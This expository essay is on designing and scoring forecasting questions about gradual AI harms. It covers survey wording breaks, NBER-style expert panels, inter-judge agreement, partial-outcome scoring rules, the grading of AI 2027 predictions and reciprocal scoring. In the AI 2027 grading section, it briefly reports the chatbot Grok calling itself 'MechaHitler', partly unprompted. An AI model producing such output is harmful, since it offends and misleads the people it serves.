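The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI. Until November 2025, it asked about using AI to produce goods or services. The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or human resources. The reported share of firms using AI rose from about 10% to about 18%.

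Firms had not all adopted AI in those weeks. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, calculates that the share grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, before the wording changed. At that pace, going from 10% to 18% would have taken about 14 months. Digital Watch reports in *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* that the share stayed between 17% and 20% under the new wording from December 2025 to May 2026.

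Suppose someone had asked in mid-2025, "Will the Census Bureau report that more than 15% of firms use AI by the end of 2025?" A forecaster who understood the trend perfectly would have said no and been wrong. The question's writer could have anticipated the problem, because the bureau needed approval for its new AI questions. According to the Census Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request*, the White House budget office extended the survey in May 2025 on condition that the bureau submit the final AI content after testing it.

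The cleanest rule is to resolve only on figures collected under the original wording. Poleg, a writer who charts the survey, similarly plots the two wordings as separate series with a visible break. If the old series ends before a question's 2030 deadline, resolvers would have to convert the new figures or annul the question.

Conversions can also produce impossible figures. Multiplying old figures by 1.8, the ratio between 18% and 10%, turns a 15% threshold into 27%, but it turns 60% into 108%. Scaling the odds instead of the share avoids this. The odds roughly doubled, from 10 in 90 to 18 in 82, and doubling the odds turns 15% into about 26% and 60% into about 75%. Either method assumes that the change in wording would have had the same effect in 2030 as it did in 2025. A writer who doesn't want to rely on that assumption should choose annulment, which leaves the forecasts unscored.

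The criteria also have to specify whose AI use counts, because a headline could call any of the three figures below "AI adoption." *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. In a survey of individuals that Allen cites, 41% reported using generative AI for work in November 2025.

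### Where the analogy fails

Temperature is a physical quantity, so research groups with different instruments and methods are measuring the same thing. Their estimates of warming in 2024 cluster around 1.55°C. Human influence over institutions has no unit, so two careful teams could build indices of it that move in opposite directions, and no further measurement would show which was right. Governments also negotiated the 1.5°C threshold, whereas someone writing a question about AI has to choose a threshold and defend it.

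The temperature record is also long enough to test methods on past crossings. Bevacqua and colleagues tested their idea on five thresholds the world had already crossed, and anyone can check a provisional method against the final dates. For example, Betts and colleagues' combination of observed and forecast years dates the 0.5°C crossing to 1988, three years later than the 20-year average does. AI indicators have no past crossings to test a rule on, and their records are often too short even to show how noisy they are. With only five yearly figures around a stable level, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the one calculated from them, so a margin for noise would be partly a guess.

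The missing decade is the hardest part to copy. Climate scientists fill it with projections from models they can check against observations. Bevacqua and colleagues started with 45 models and kept the 26 whose warming trends for 1981–2014 were consistent with the observed trend. No model of how AI changes institutions has passed a comparable test. A projection of oversight or public knowledge over the missing decade would be only another forecast, and scoring forecasters against it would reward them for agreeing with whoever made it.

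Question writers should therefore copy the averaging and leave out the projections. For most AI indicators, that means using a trailing average of three to five years and accepting an answer a year or two late. If a harm has no usable data series, somebody will have to judge whether it has occurred.

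## Asking a panel of experts whether the harm has occurred

Since 1978, the Business Cycle Dating Committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization, has decided after the fact when each US recession began and ended. Like a gradual harm, a recession has no obvious starting day, and no single statistic defines it. The US government publishes no dates of its own, so most researchers and journalists use the committee's.

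### How the recession committee decides

NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that is spread across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee looks for some depth, spread and duration, but an extreme reading on one can make up for a weak reading on another. Members mostly consult six monthly series: personal income without government transfers, two measures of employment, consumer spending, business sales and industrial production. They have no fixed rule for choosing or weighting the series.

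They also have no deadline. They wait until they have no doubt about a turning point and until the statistical agencies have made their usual revisions. Since 1978, the committee has announced the start of a recession 4 to 12 months after the economy peaked, with an average of about 7 months. It has announced the end 8 to 21 months after the economy bottomed out, with an average of about 15 months.

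In April 2010, the NBER committee that dates US recessions held a rare in-person meeting but declined to say that the recession that began in December 2007 was over. Frankel, a committee member, describes the meeting in *NBER Committee Holds Off Declaring Recession's 2009 End Until It is Sure*. Five months later, the committee dated the end to June 2009. In *What Determines when a Recession is a Recession*, Frankel explains that the committee tries to be definitive and leaves quick judgments to the hundreds of other observers. As of October 2025, it had never changed a date it had announced.

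The committee's discretion matters most in unusual cases. In 2020, the economy shrank for only two months, less than the "more than a few" in the committee's definition. The committee called it a recession anyway because the drop was so deep and widespread. It also gave weight to unemployment insurance claims, which it normally almost ignores, because the monthly job surveys cover the period around the 12th and had missed the collapse in late March.

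The 2001 recession did not include two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, so the rule of thumb newspapers often use would have missed it. Its end was also hard to date. By July 2003, GDP was 3.3% above its previous peak, but employment had not begun to recover. The committee relied on GDP as the broadest measure and chose November 2001 as the end. Someone who cared mainly about jobs could reasonably have said the slump was still going on.

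### What critics say about the committee

Frankel reports common complaints that the committee causes needless delay and replaces an objective rule with the judgment of unelected professors. Hamilton, in *The Econbrowser Recession Indicator Index*, adds that outsiders might wonder, "perhaps without justification", whether politics affects the timing of its announcements. A president could benefit if the committee announced a recession late or its end early.

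Hamilton's alternative uses only GDP. A single quarter's growth is a poor guide, because GDP grew in 19 of the 45 quarters that the committee had placed in recessions by the time he and a colleague studied them. But recessions tend to persist, so his method combines each quarter's growth with that of other quarters to estimate the probability of a recession. He considers a recession under way when the probability rises above 67% and over when it falls below 33%. He began publishing the index in 2005, so its real-time results can be compared with the committee's decisions.

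| Turning point | Committee's announcement | Announcement from Hamilton's index |
|---|---|---|
| Recession began after December 2007 | December 1, 2008 | January 30, 2009 |
| Recession ended in June 2009 | September 20, 2010 | April 30, 2010 |
| Recession began after February 2020 | June 8, 2020 | July 30, 2020 |
| Recession ended in April 2020 | July 19, 2021 | January 28, 2021 |

The index was about two months slower than the committee to identify each recession and roughly five months faster to identify its end, and the two agreed on the dates. It did worse in a simulation on older data, where it stretched the recession of 1990–91 to about two years, compared with the committee's eight months. Although the index follows a mechanical rule, it still needed human judgment in 2020, when the second quarter was so extreme that it distorted the index's estimates and Hamilton decided to stop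 updating them.

Romer and Romer (2019), in *NBER Business Cycle Dating*, criticize the procedure as members of the committee. They would define a recession by rising slack (idle workers and unused capacity) instead of falling activity, and would give statistical methods a larger role without eliminating judgment. They show that researchers in the early postwar decades relied on the unemployment rate and several series not adjusted for inflation, neither of which the modern committee uses. They consider the dates from before the Great Depression so inconsistent with later ones that NBER should either re-examine them or present them separately.

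Whether NBER declares a recession by 2040 therefore depends partly on what its committee looks at in 2040. This is a small worry for recessions, because the committee has a long record and a fairly stable definition. Even so, the record contains only 12 announcements in 48 years, as NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* page still listed April 2020 as the latest turning point in August 2026. The worry is larger for a new panel on AI harms, which would have no past announcements.

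### Panels in AI forecasting

In 2019, a group called Parallel Forecast launched the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, whose members were volunteers with technical expertise in AI. Any forecasting project could ask them to settle a question that had no other resolution source.

One purpose was to judge what would have happened under different conditions. Suppose someone in 2000 had forecast that by 2020 a program could reach superhuman strength at the board game Othello just by playing against itself. The methods very plausibly existed by 2020, but nobody had built the program, so on a strict reading the forecast was wrong. The Council could instead judge whether a team with stated resources would have succeeded. Deciding whether AI caused a fall in employment also requires judging what would have happened without AI.

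Metaculus generally avoids questions that depend on opinion and advises writers to ask about objective facts. A question about a gradual harm could easily resolve as Ambiguous and go unscored. Question writers can avoid this by naming a panel in the resolution criteria, like the Resolution Councils that Metaculus assigns to some questions, and making its decision final. The question can then resolve while outside experts are still arguing.

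Sempere's *AI safety forecasting questions*, a 2023 list commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses panels much more freely. Many of its questions resolve to the best estimate of a "resolution council". One asks what percentage of GDP will go to salaries in 2040. Another asks how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040, which the government will probably not reveal.

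Sempere is less sure about using a council to decide how much extinction risk comes from the first training run of a given size. That "defeats the point a bit", because the council's members wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters. A good test for any panel question is whether the judges will know more than the forecasters did. For example, judges in 2036 could use ten years of records that today's forecasters don't have to decide whether citizens found it harder to appeal official decisions than in 2026, but they might have little more to go on than the forecasters did when deciding how dangerous 2036 had been.

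The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a more recent example. The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, the Institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

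Nobody is likely to test an AI system against professionals in every occupation, so a vote is a practical way to fill the gap in the evidence. The wording could still divide the voters, because a system could meet the main definition but not the one in a footnote. The main definition requires a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The footnote describes a system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

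The panel also might not last as long as the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented the panel as a three-year project, but the question runs until 2100, and the announcement doesn't say who would vote in 2090.

A forecast of a panel's opinion can easily be mistaken for a forecast of the outcome, as happened with an earlier LEAP question. Experts predicted what percentage of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that "rapid progress" best described AI's development. The average expert answered 23%, and the Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after readers objected.

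The expected share of panelists who give an answer can differ a lot from the chance that most of them give it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, and that 60% of a large panel would recognize it if it happened, while 20% would claim to see it if it didn't. The expected share who say "rapid" is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%, but the chance that most say "rapid" is about 20%.

### Designing a panel for a gradual harm

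Suppose a question asks whether, between 2025 and 2036, AI made adults in a given country less able to contest decisions that governments and large firms make about them. Nine judges will answer it in 2037. The question writer has to decide how to choose the judges and how they will work.

NBER's president appoints members of the committee that dates US recessions after consulting the committee's chair and the chair of NBER's board. For an AI harm, the body that appoints the judges should have no stake in the answer, which rules out AI companies and anyone with money on the forecast. If three bodies, such as a science academy, a statistical society and a bar association, each appointed three judges, it would be harder for any one of them to choose a panel that favors its preferred answer. The criteria should name the bodies and not the judges, because judges may retire before the question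 is resolved.

**Replacing members over decades.** Robert Hall chaired the recession committee from 1978 until 2024. Such a long tenure keeps the standard stable but makes it depend on one person. With six-year terms and three replacements every two years, six of the nine judges would remain after each round. Question writers should also specify who fills a seat if an appointing body closes.

The **rubric** is the written standard that judges apply, with examples of cases that do and don't qualify. For a slow harm, it also has to keep the baseline from shifting. Judges appointed in 2036 might be so used to being unable to reach a human official that they think it normal. The question writer should therefore save evidence in advance, including how people appealed a refused loan or benefit in 2025, how long appeals took and how often they succeeded. Judges can then compare 2036 with that record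 rather than with their memories.

Each judge should submit a rating and written reasons before seeing anyone else's. The panel can then discuss the question, vote again and publish both rounds. If nine judges are independent and each is right 70% of the time, the chance that a majority is right is about 90%. If all nine rely on the same report, they are right or wrong together, so the panel is no more accurate than one judge. If they are split evenly among three independent reports, the panel is as accurate as three independent judges, whose majority is right 78% of the time.

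A majority vote can also be less accurate than a single judge. If a harm is so subtle that each judge has only a 40% chance of recognizing it, a majority of nine independent judges will recognize it only 27% of the time.

Suppose nine judges vote independently, and each recognizes a real harm 70% of the time and wrongly reports one 30% of the time. A simple majority catches 90% of real harms and raises a false alarm in 10% of cases without harm. Requiring six votes reduces false alarms to 2.5% but catches only 73% of real harms. The question writer has to choose a voting rule based on which mistake is worse, and specify what happens if a judge abstains.

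The recession committee can wait as long as it likes, but forecasters need a fixed date for the judgment. That date should be late enough for the main statistics and court records to be available, which is why the example uses 2037 rather than the last day of 2036. The judges should publish their reasons, as the committee does for each turning point, so that their successors can apply the same standard.

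### Measuring agreement between judges

Raw agreement can be misleading when most cases have the same answer. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two judges, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For example, two judges might decide whether each of 20 government offices has become harder to appeal to. Both say yes for two offices and no for 14. They disagree on the other four, with each judge saying yes for two.

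The two judges agree on 16 of 20 offices, or 80%. But each judge says yes 20% of the time, so by chance they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of the offices. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, which is much less impressive than 80% agreement. For a panel of nine, the organizers can average kappa across all 36 pairs of judges.

A single question is not enough to calculate kappa, so the judges should rate a set of practice cases first. If kappa is low, the organizers can improve the rubric before forecasting opens. A high kappa would show that the judges apply the rubric in the same way, but they could still all be wrong.

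Organizers should expect experts to disagree about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest. Experts judging whether a harm has occurred would have more evidence than those forecasters, but some of the disagreement would probably remain.

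### Forecasting the harm or the judges

The main objection to panel questions is that they forecast opinion and not the world. Suppose a forecaster thinks the harm has a 30% chance of occurring. They expect the panel to recognize a real harm 60% of the time and to report one wrongly 5% of the time. The right forecast of a yes verdict is:

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.18 + 0.035 = 21.5%

An honest forecaster who believes the risk is 30% should therefore answer 21.5%, and one who is certain of the harm should answer only 60%. The objection is right about what the number means, and publishing it as the probability of the harm is a mistake.

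Every resolution source depends on people, and official statistics can also miss what a question writer had in mind, as the Census Bureau's change of survey wording showed. But a panel relies more on judgment, because it has to interpret its evidence, while the bureau's staff tally responses to a fixed questionnaire.

A better reply is that an imperfect verdict can still be informative. In the example, a yes verdict would raise the chance that the harm was real from 30% to 84% (0.18 / 0.215), and a no would lower it to 15% (0.12 / 0.785). Readers can also work out the probability of harm from the 21.5% forecast, which equals 5% plus 55% of that probability. Subtracting 5 points and dividing by 0.55 gives 30%.

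Readers can't infer a forecaster's probability of the harm from a forecast of the panel's verdict unless they know what error rates the forecaster assumed. A 21.5% forecast of a yes verdict could come from someone who expects the panel to make errors, or from someone who trusts it completely and thinks the harm has a 21.5% chance. The simplest solution is to ask forecasters for both the probability of the harm and the probability of a yes verdict. Only the forecast of the verdict can be scored against the panel's decision, but the difference between the two shows how far forecasters trust the panel. If there will be no verdict, forecasters could instead try to predict one another's answers.

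Organizers can also test the judges on past cases. For example, they could show the judges the evidence on leaded gasoline that was available in 1965 and ask whether the gasoline was harming public health. Judges will find it hard to ignore an outcome they already know, so less famous cases would work better. The results would still be only a rough guide to the panel's error rates on AI, and pressure on the judges could raise those rates.

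Asking people to predict the panel's verdict, rather than give their own opinion, also means that someone who will see harm whatever happens can still score well by accurately forecasting what the rest of the panel will say.

A yes/no verdict also discards information that the panel has. A five-to-four vote and a unanimous vote would both resolve the question yes, and a forecaster who had said 60% would get a Brier score of 0.16 in either case.

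## Resolving a question by degree

A yes/no outcome loses even more information when the harm comes in degrees. Suppose a question asks whether labor's share of US output will fall by at least five percentage points between 2026 and 2036. Falls of 0.1 and 4.9 points both resolve it no, and falls of 5 and 15 points both resolve it yes. A forecaster who said 45% because she expected a fall of just under five points gets the same score whether the share falls by 0.1 points or 4.9.

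A question writer can keep more information by resolving the question to a fraction between 0 and 1, asking about several thresholds, or asking for a number and letting forecasters spread their probability over the possible values.

### A fraction as the outcome

Let x be the fall in labor's share divided by ten points. A four-point fall then resolves the question at 0.4. No fall, or a rise, counts as 0, and a fall of ten points or more counts as 1. A forecaster reports p, and the Brier score is (p − x)² as before. If μ is the value of x that the forecaster expects on average, the expected score is:

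E[(p − x)²] = (p − μ)² + Var(x)

The variance term doesn't depend on p, so the best report is p = μ. The logarithmic score, −[x ln p + (1 − x) ln(1 − p)], gives the same answer. Its expected value has μ in place of x, and the slope of that expected value with respect to p, −μ/p + (1 − μ)/(1 − p), is zero when p = μ.

A perfect forecast always gets a squared score of 0, but it gets a logarithmic score of 0 only when x is 0 or 1. For example, a forecast of 0.4 when x is 0.4 gets a logarithmic score of 0.67. Organizers who average logarithmic scores across questions should first subtract the best possible score on each one.

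So p is an expected degree of harm, and it is a probability only if x must be either 0 or 1. This can hide differences between forecasts. Suppose Ana is certain that labor's share will fall by four points, while Ben sees a 40% chance of a ten-point fall and a 60% chance of none. Both should report 0.4, and they will get the same score whatever happens. A government that sees only the 0.4 can't tell whether to expect a moderate loss or to insure against a severe one. A headline that reports it as "a 40% chance of harm" would misrepresent Ana's forecast, because she is certain of some harm.

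When judges supply x, the writer also has to choose between averaging their ratings and counting their votes. If all nine judges rate a harm at 0.4, the average is 0.4. If they vote on whether a serious harm occurred, all nine might vote no, for a vote share of 0. A vote share measures how many judges think a serious harm occurred, so a writer who wants the degree of harm should ask for ratings.

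### Ladders and ordered categories

A threshold ladder asks several yes/no questions about the same quantity. For labor's share, the thresholds could be falls of at least 2.5, 5 and 7.5 points. Ana would answer 100%, 0% and 0%, and Ben would answer 40% to all three. If the share falls by four points, Ana's average Brier score is 0 and Ben's is (0.36 + 0.16 + 0.16) / 3 = 0.23.

Ladders also expose contradictory forecasts. A forecaster who gives 30% to a fall of at least 5 points and 35% to a fall of at least 7.5 has made an error that software can flag before he submits.

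The writer can instead offer ordered categories, such as none, mild, moderate and severe. The ordinary Brier score ignores their order. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the guide to a public forecasting site run by the company Good Judgment, explains that the ordinary rule gives no credit for near misses, so GJ Open scores ordered questions differently. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, give the formula for such a score, which is usually called the ranked probability score:

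Score = (1 / (M − 1)) × Σ (Fₘ − Dₘ)²

M is the number of categories. Fₘ is the probability that the forecaster gave to category m and everything below it. Dₘ is 1 if the outcome was in category m or below, and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over every category except the last, where Fₘ and Dₘ are always 1.

Suppose judges decide that a harm was moderate. Cara and Dev each gave "moderate" a 40% chance, but Dev gave "no harm" a much higher chance than Cara did.

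| Forecaster | None | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Ordinary Brier score, summed over categories | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Dev | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 0.54 | 0.14 |

Cara's cumulative forecasts are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the outcomes are 0, 0 and 1, so her score is (0.01 + 0.25 + 0.01) / 3. The three terms in the sum are the Brier scores of a three-step ladder, so the two designs reward the same answers and differ mainly in how the question looks to forecasters. Merkle and Hartman analyzed 76 questions from a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, 21% of which had ordered answers.

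This score weights every boundary between categories equally, so the question writer's choice of boundaries determines which errors are penalized most. If a question had four boundaries between 0 and 2 points and one at 10, the score would mostly measure whether forecasters could tell tiny harms apart.

### Forecasting the whole distribution

If a statistical office publishes the quantity, the writer can ask for the number itself. Each forecaster gives a full distribution F, where F(y) is the probability that the result will be y or less. The continuous ranked probability score compares F with the actual value v:

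CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1[y ≥ v])² dy

The term 1[y ≥ v] is 1 when y is at least v and 0 otherwise. The score is equivalent to a ladder of thresholds with infinitely many steps, and it has the same units as the quantity. If a forecaster puts all the probability on one number, the score equals the size of the error, so someone certain of a five-point fall scores 1 point if the fall is four.

Someone who spreads probability evenly from 0 to 10 points does slightly better, with a score of (4³ + 6³) / 300 = 0.93 points. Ben does much worse, with a score of 4 × 0.6² + 6 × 0.4² = 2.4 points, because he gave no weight to anything near four.

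| Design | Ana's report | Ana's score after a four-point fall | Ben's report | Ben's score after a four-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ladder of three thresholds | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 40%, 40%, 40% | 0.23 |
| Full distribution | All on 4 points | 0 points | 60% on 0 and 40% on 10 | 2.4 points |

The full distribution keeps the most information and has no ceiling, so a 15-point fall still counts as worse than a 10-point one. But it needs a numerical series, and many people find it harder to give a distribution than a few probabilities. A ladder is a good compromise for a published series. A fraction suits a harm that only judges can rate, though the question writer can often avoid the fraction's ambiguity by turning the judges' scale into ordered categories.

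### Partial outcomes on forecasting platforms

Metaculus administrators can't resolve a yes/no question to anything between yes and no, so a writer who wants to measure the degree of harm has to ask for a number or write a series of yes/no questions with different thresholds. When an outcome is in serious doubt, GJ Open may refer the question to outside experts or void it.

Prediction markets have more readily allowed partial resolutions because they can pay out in proportion. Manifold has let whoever resolves a yes/no question choose a percentage. On Polymarket, where people trade with real money, many contracts have included a clause that pays each side half if organizers cancel an event.

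A 50-50 payout of this kind means that the question has no answer, while 0.5 on a scale of harm means that half the harm occurred. If resolvers use 0.5 for both, a forecaster who always says 0.5 gets a perfect score whenever there is too little evidence to resolve the question. The criteria should reserve 0.5 for harm in the middle of the scale and annul the question when nobody can tell how much harm occurred.

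Partial credit also needs a stated value. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions as hits, partials and misses. Of the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. Its score is 48% if partials count for nothing, 57% if they count for half, and 62% if they count for three-quarters. One partial went to a forecast about the backlash against data centers in the United States. Opposition became a campaign issue, but the forecast also predicted an effect on the 2026 election results. Splitting the forecast into two questions would have made partial credit unnecessary.

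### How the grades for *AI 2027* came about

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario of AI development that ends with systems far more capable than people, and tried to make it as quantitative as possible. Ten months later, two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that, overall, real progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

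The 65% is an average of speeds, which can exceed 1, and not the share of predictions that came true. It also depends on the averaging method. Grouping the 15 quantitative predictions by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they see as less central to the pace of progress. That is a fair reason, but a rule written in April 2025 would have fixed the method before anyone knew which average was higher.

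The baseline also mattered. One prediction concerned the length of coding task that AI systems can complete 80% of the time, as measured by the research organization METR. Actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the scenario's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph the scenario's authors had shared, which contained an error.

The most disputed grade was 17% for "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up AI software research. The blog Second Thoughts took this to mean that uplift was only 17% of the predicted level. Both graders objected in the comments. Kokotajlo explained that uplift had risen at about the expected rate, but that the graders had since lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, which shifted the whole trend line down. Lifland wrote that the pace was "17% slower" than predicted, which would literally mean a grade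 of 83%. This was probably a slip, but it shows how easily people misread a fraction when the scale isn't written beside it. The blogger corrected the post.

The overall figure then rose to about 75% as of July 2026, according to a note added to the Lifland and Kokotajlo post. An August update by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, gave 70% to 90% depending on the metrics and the averaging method. Some of that rise may reflect faster progress, but the set of predictions had also changed. The group had dropped the late-2025 computing predictions and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including one on which progress had been very slow. It had also left another prediction ungraded for lack of data. The group doubted its measure of AI's prominence in public life, because the survey it had chosen showed no increase even though AI seemed much more prominent than a year before.

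*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) compared the acceleration of AI progress due to AI itself, a quantity closely related to uplift, with the *AI 2027* scenario. On METR's estimates, this acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario, a divergence that a single average had hidden.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, which is a reason to suspect leniency, but there is little sign of it. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* judged that the scenario's mid-2025 predictions were only about a month late. Because those predictions looked about four months ahead, a one-month delay implies a pace of roughly 80%, a more generous grade than Lifland and Kokotajlo gave themselves.

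Their verdicts on the scenario's descriptive passages are harder to check, because they used phrases such as "fairly accurate" without defining a scale. The scenario predicted that developers would update models "frequently", and a reader who took this to mean daily or weekly gave it a B or B-minus. It also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users prompted them. In 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly in response to users and partly on its own, and the graders could not decide how much this counted against the prediction.

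### Fixing the scale in advance

Most of these difficulties arise when people decide what a grade means only after the results are in. A question writer can publish descriptions of each grade before forecasting opens, for example when a panel will judge in 2037 whether AI has made it harder to contest official decisions.

| Rating | What the judges would find, compared with the 2025 record |
|---|---|
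| 0 | People can reach an official with power to overturn a decision as easily as in 2025 |
| 0.25 | They can still reach one in every major public service, but typically wait at least twice as long |
| 0.5 | In about half of the major services, no official they can reach has that power |
| 0.75 | Only a court can overturn most decisions |
| 1 | Courts, too, almost always defer to the system's decision |

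Forecasters report an expected rating, so the numbers assigned to the levels matter as much as the descriptions. Someone certain of long waits and nothing worse would report 0.25 on this scale, but 0.1 if the writer had assigned that level 0.1. The writer should space the levels by how bad they are, or keep them as ordered categories and not average them. The criteria should also list the "major services", because judges who count different offices could reach different ratings.

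The graders should be as independent as any other panel, which rules out people grading their own forecasts.

If eight judges give a score of 0.25 and one gives 1, the mean is 0.33 and the median is 0.25. A single extreme score has little effect on the median, while the mean reflects more of the disagreement. The criteria should also cover rounding. It is better to leave a mean unrounded, because rounding to the nearest quarter would turn 0.12 into 0 and 0.13 into 0.25.

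**Partial attribution to AI** is the hardest part of the scale. Suppose judges rate the whole change at 0.4 and believe that half of it would not have happened without AI. Multiplying gives 0.2, but a change of 0.8 with a quarter due to AI also gives 0.2. The organizers should publish both the rating and the share due to AI, and ask separate questions about the whole change and the part due to AI.

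Forecasters can't safely calculate the expected change due to AI by multiplying the average change by AI's average share of it. Suppose a large change (0.8, three-quarters due to AI) and a small one (0.2, one-quarter due to AI) are equally likely. The average change is 0.5 and the average AI share is one-half, so multiplying them gives 0.25. The correct expectation is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325, which is higher because AI's share is greater when the change is larger.

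The criteria must also specify how to divide a multiplicative change among its causes. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Taking 80% of the extra speed gives a factor of 1.8. Taking 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74, which is close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used. For a tenfold acceleration, the same two methods would give 8.2 and 6.3.

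The finished criteria might read:

Nine judges each choose a rating from the published table, first for the whole change since 2025 and then for the part that would not have happened without AI. On either question, a judge may instead declare the evidence insufficient. Each question resolves at the unrounded mean of its ratings, but the organizers annul a question if four or more judges declare the evidence insufficient.

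## Scoring forecasts when no outcome will be available

Annulling a question for lack of evidence is fair, but forecasters who expect an annulment have little reason to work on the question. For some gradual harms, they can be nearly certain of one. Nobody will observe how far labor's share of output would have fallen without AI, and few of today's forecasters will be alive to collect a prize for a question about 2100. A severe harm could also make the prize worthless. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of an adviser whom a firm pays at the end of the quarter. She has an incentive to report zero risk of bankruptcy, because she won't be paid if the firm fails.

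Forecasters still have a reason to report honestly if each question only has a chance of being resolved. Suppose an organizer asks the same question about 50 countries but can afford expert panels for only five. If she picks the five at random after forecasting closes, each forecast has a one-in-ten chance of being scored. The expected penalty is then a tenth of what it would be if every forecast received a Brier score, so the same forecast minimizes both. She can make the prizes ten times larger so that forecasting is still worth the effort.

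If no outcome will be available, organizers can only score forecasts by comparing them with one another. The simplest method is to reward people for giving the same answer, but this discourages them from using what they alone know. Lehmann's example is a game in which two players label a picture and score if their labels match. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player is more likely to type that.

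### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a method that works in three steps.

1. The organizers recruit forecasters with strong track records and split them at random into two teams that cannot communicate.
2. Members of each team research the question together, and each submits a forecast of the other team's median forecast.
3. The organizers pay each forecaster a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between her forecast and that median.

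Suppose the question is how many percentage points AI will cut from labor's share of income by 2036, and the second team's median forecast is 3. Measured against that median, a member of the first team who forecast 4 has a squared error of 1, and one who forecast 6 has a squared error of 9. The organizers can pay both forecasters the next day.

The teams cannot coordinate, so each forecaster has to guess what skilled strangers will say. If the strangers are trying to get the right answer, the forecaster should guess that they will give the right answer. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say 0 without effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling, and they win only if all three answers match.

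All three answers are stable, because once two people have settled on one of them, such as 0, the third loses by saying anything else. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does careful research, and expect that the same research would lead them to the same number, only 500 million is stable. The argument therefore depends on forecasters believing that careful research leads different people to the same answer.

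Reciprocal scoring also lets organizers ask directly about a policy's effects, which conditional forecasts can obscure. Governments are more likely to mandate masks when an epidemic is severe, so a forecaster may expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if she thinks masks save lives. Similarly, she may expect higher unemployment if a government taxes automation, because governments would do so only after heavy job losses. With reciprocal scoring, organizers can instead ask what would happen if the government introduced the tax tomorrow and nothing else changed, because they don't need to observe the outcome to score the answers.

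### Two studies of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method with ten questions that would resolve on June 30, on topics including the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of COVID-19 cases in New York. They recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed checks or gave contradictory answers. Each participant gave five percentiles for every question, from the 5th to the 95th.

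The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In the first, $100 prizes went to the five people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes. In the second, they went to the five closest to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. In the third, a lottery decided who won the same prizes. The table gives each group's median score in standard deviations from the lottery group's average error, so lower is better.

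| Basis for the prizes | People | Score for the best guess | Score for all five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Closeness to outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters themselves | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Reciprocal scoring performed about as well as ordinary scoring on best guesses, and both clearly beat the lottery. On all five percentiles, ordinary scoring did better, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03).

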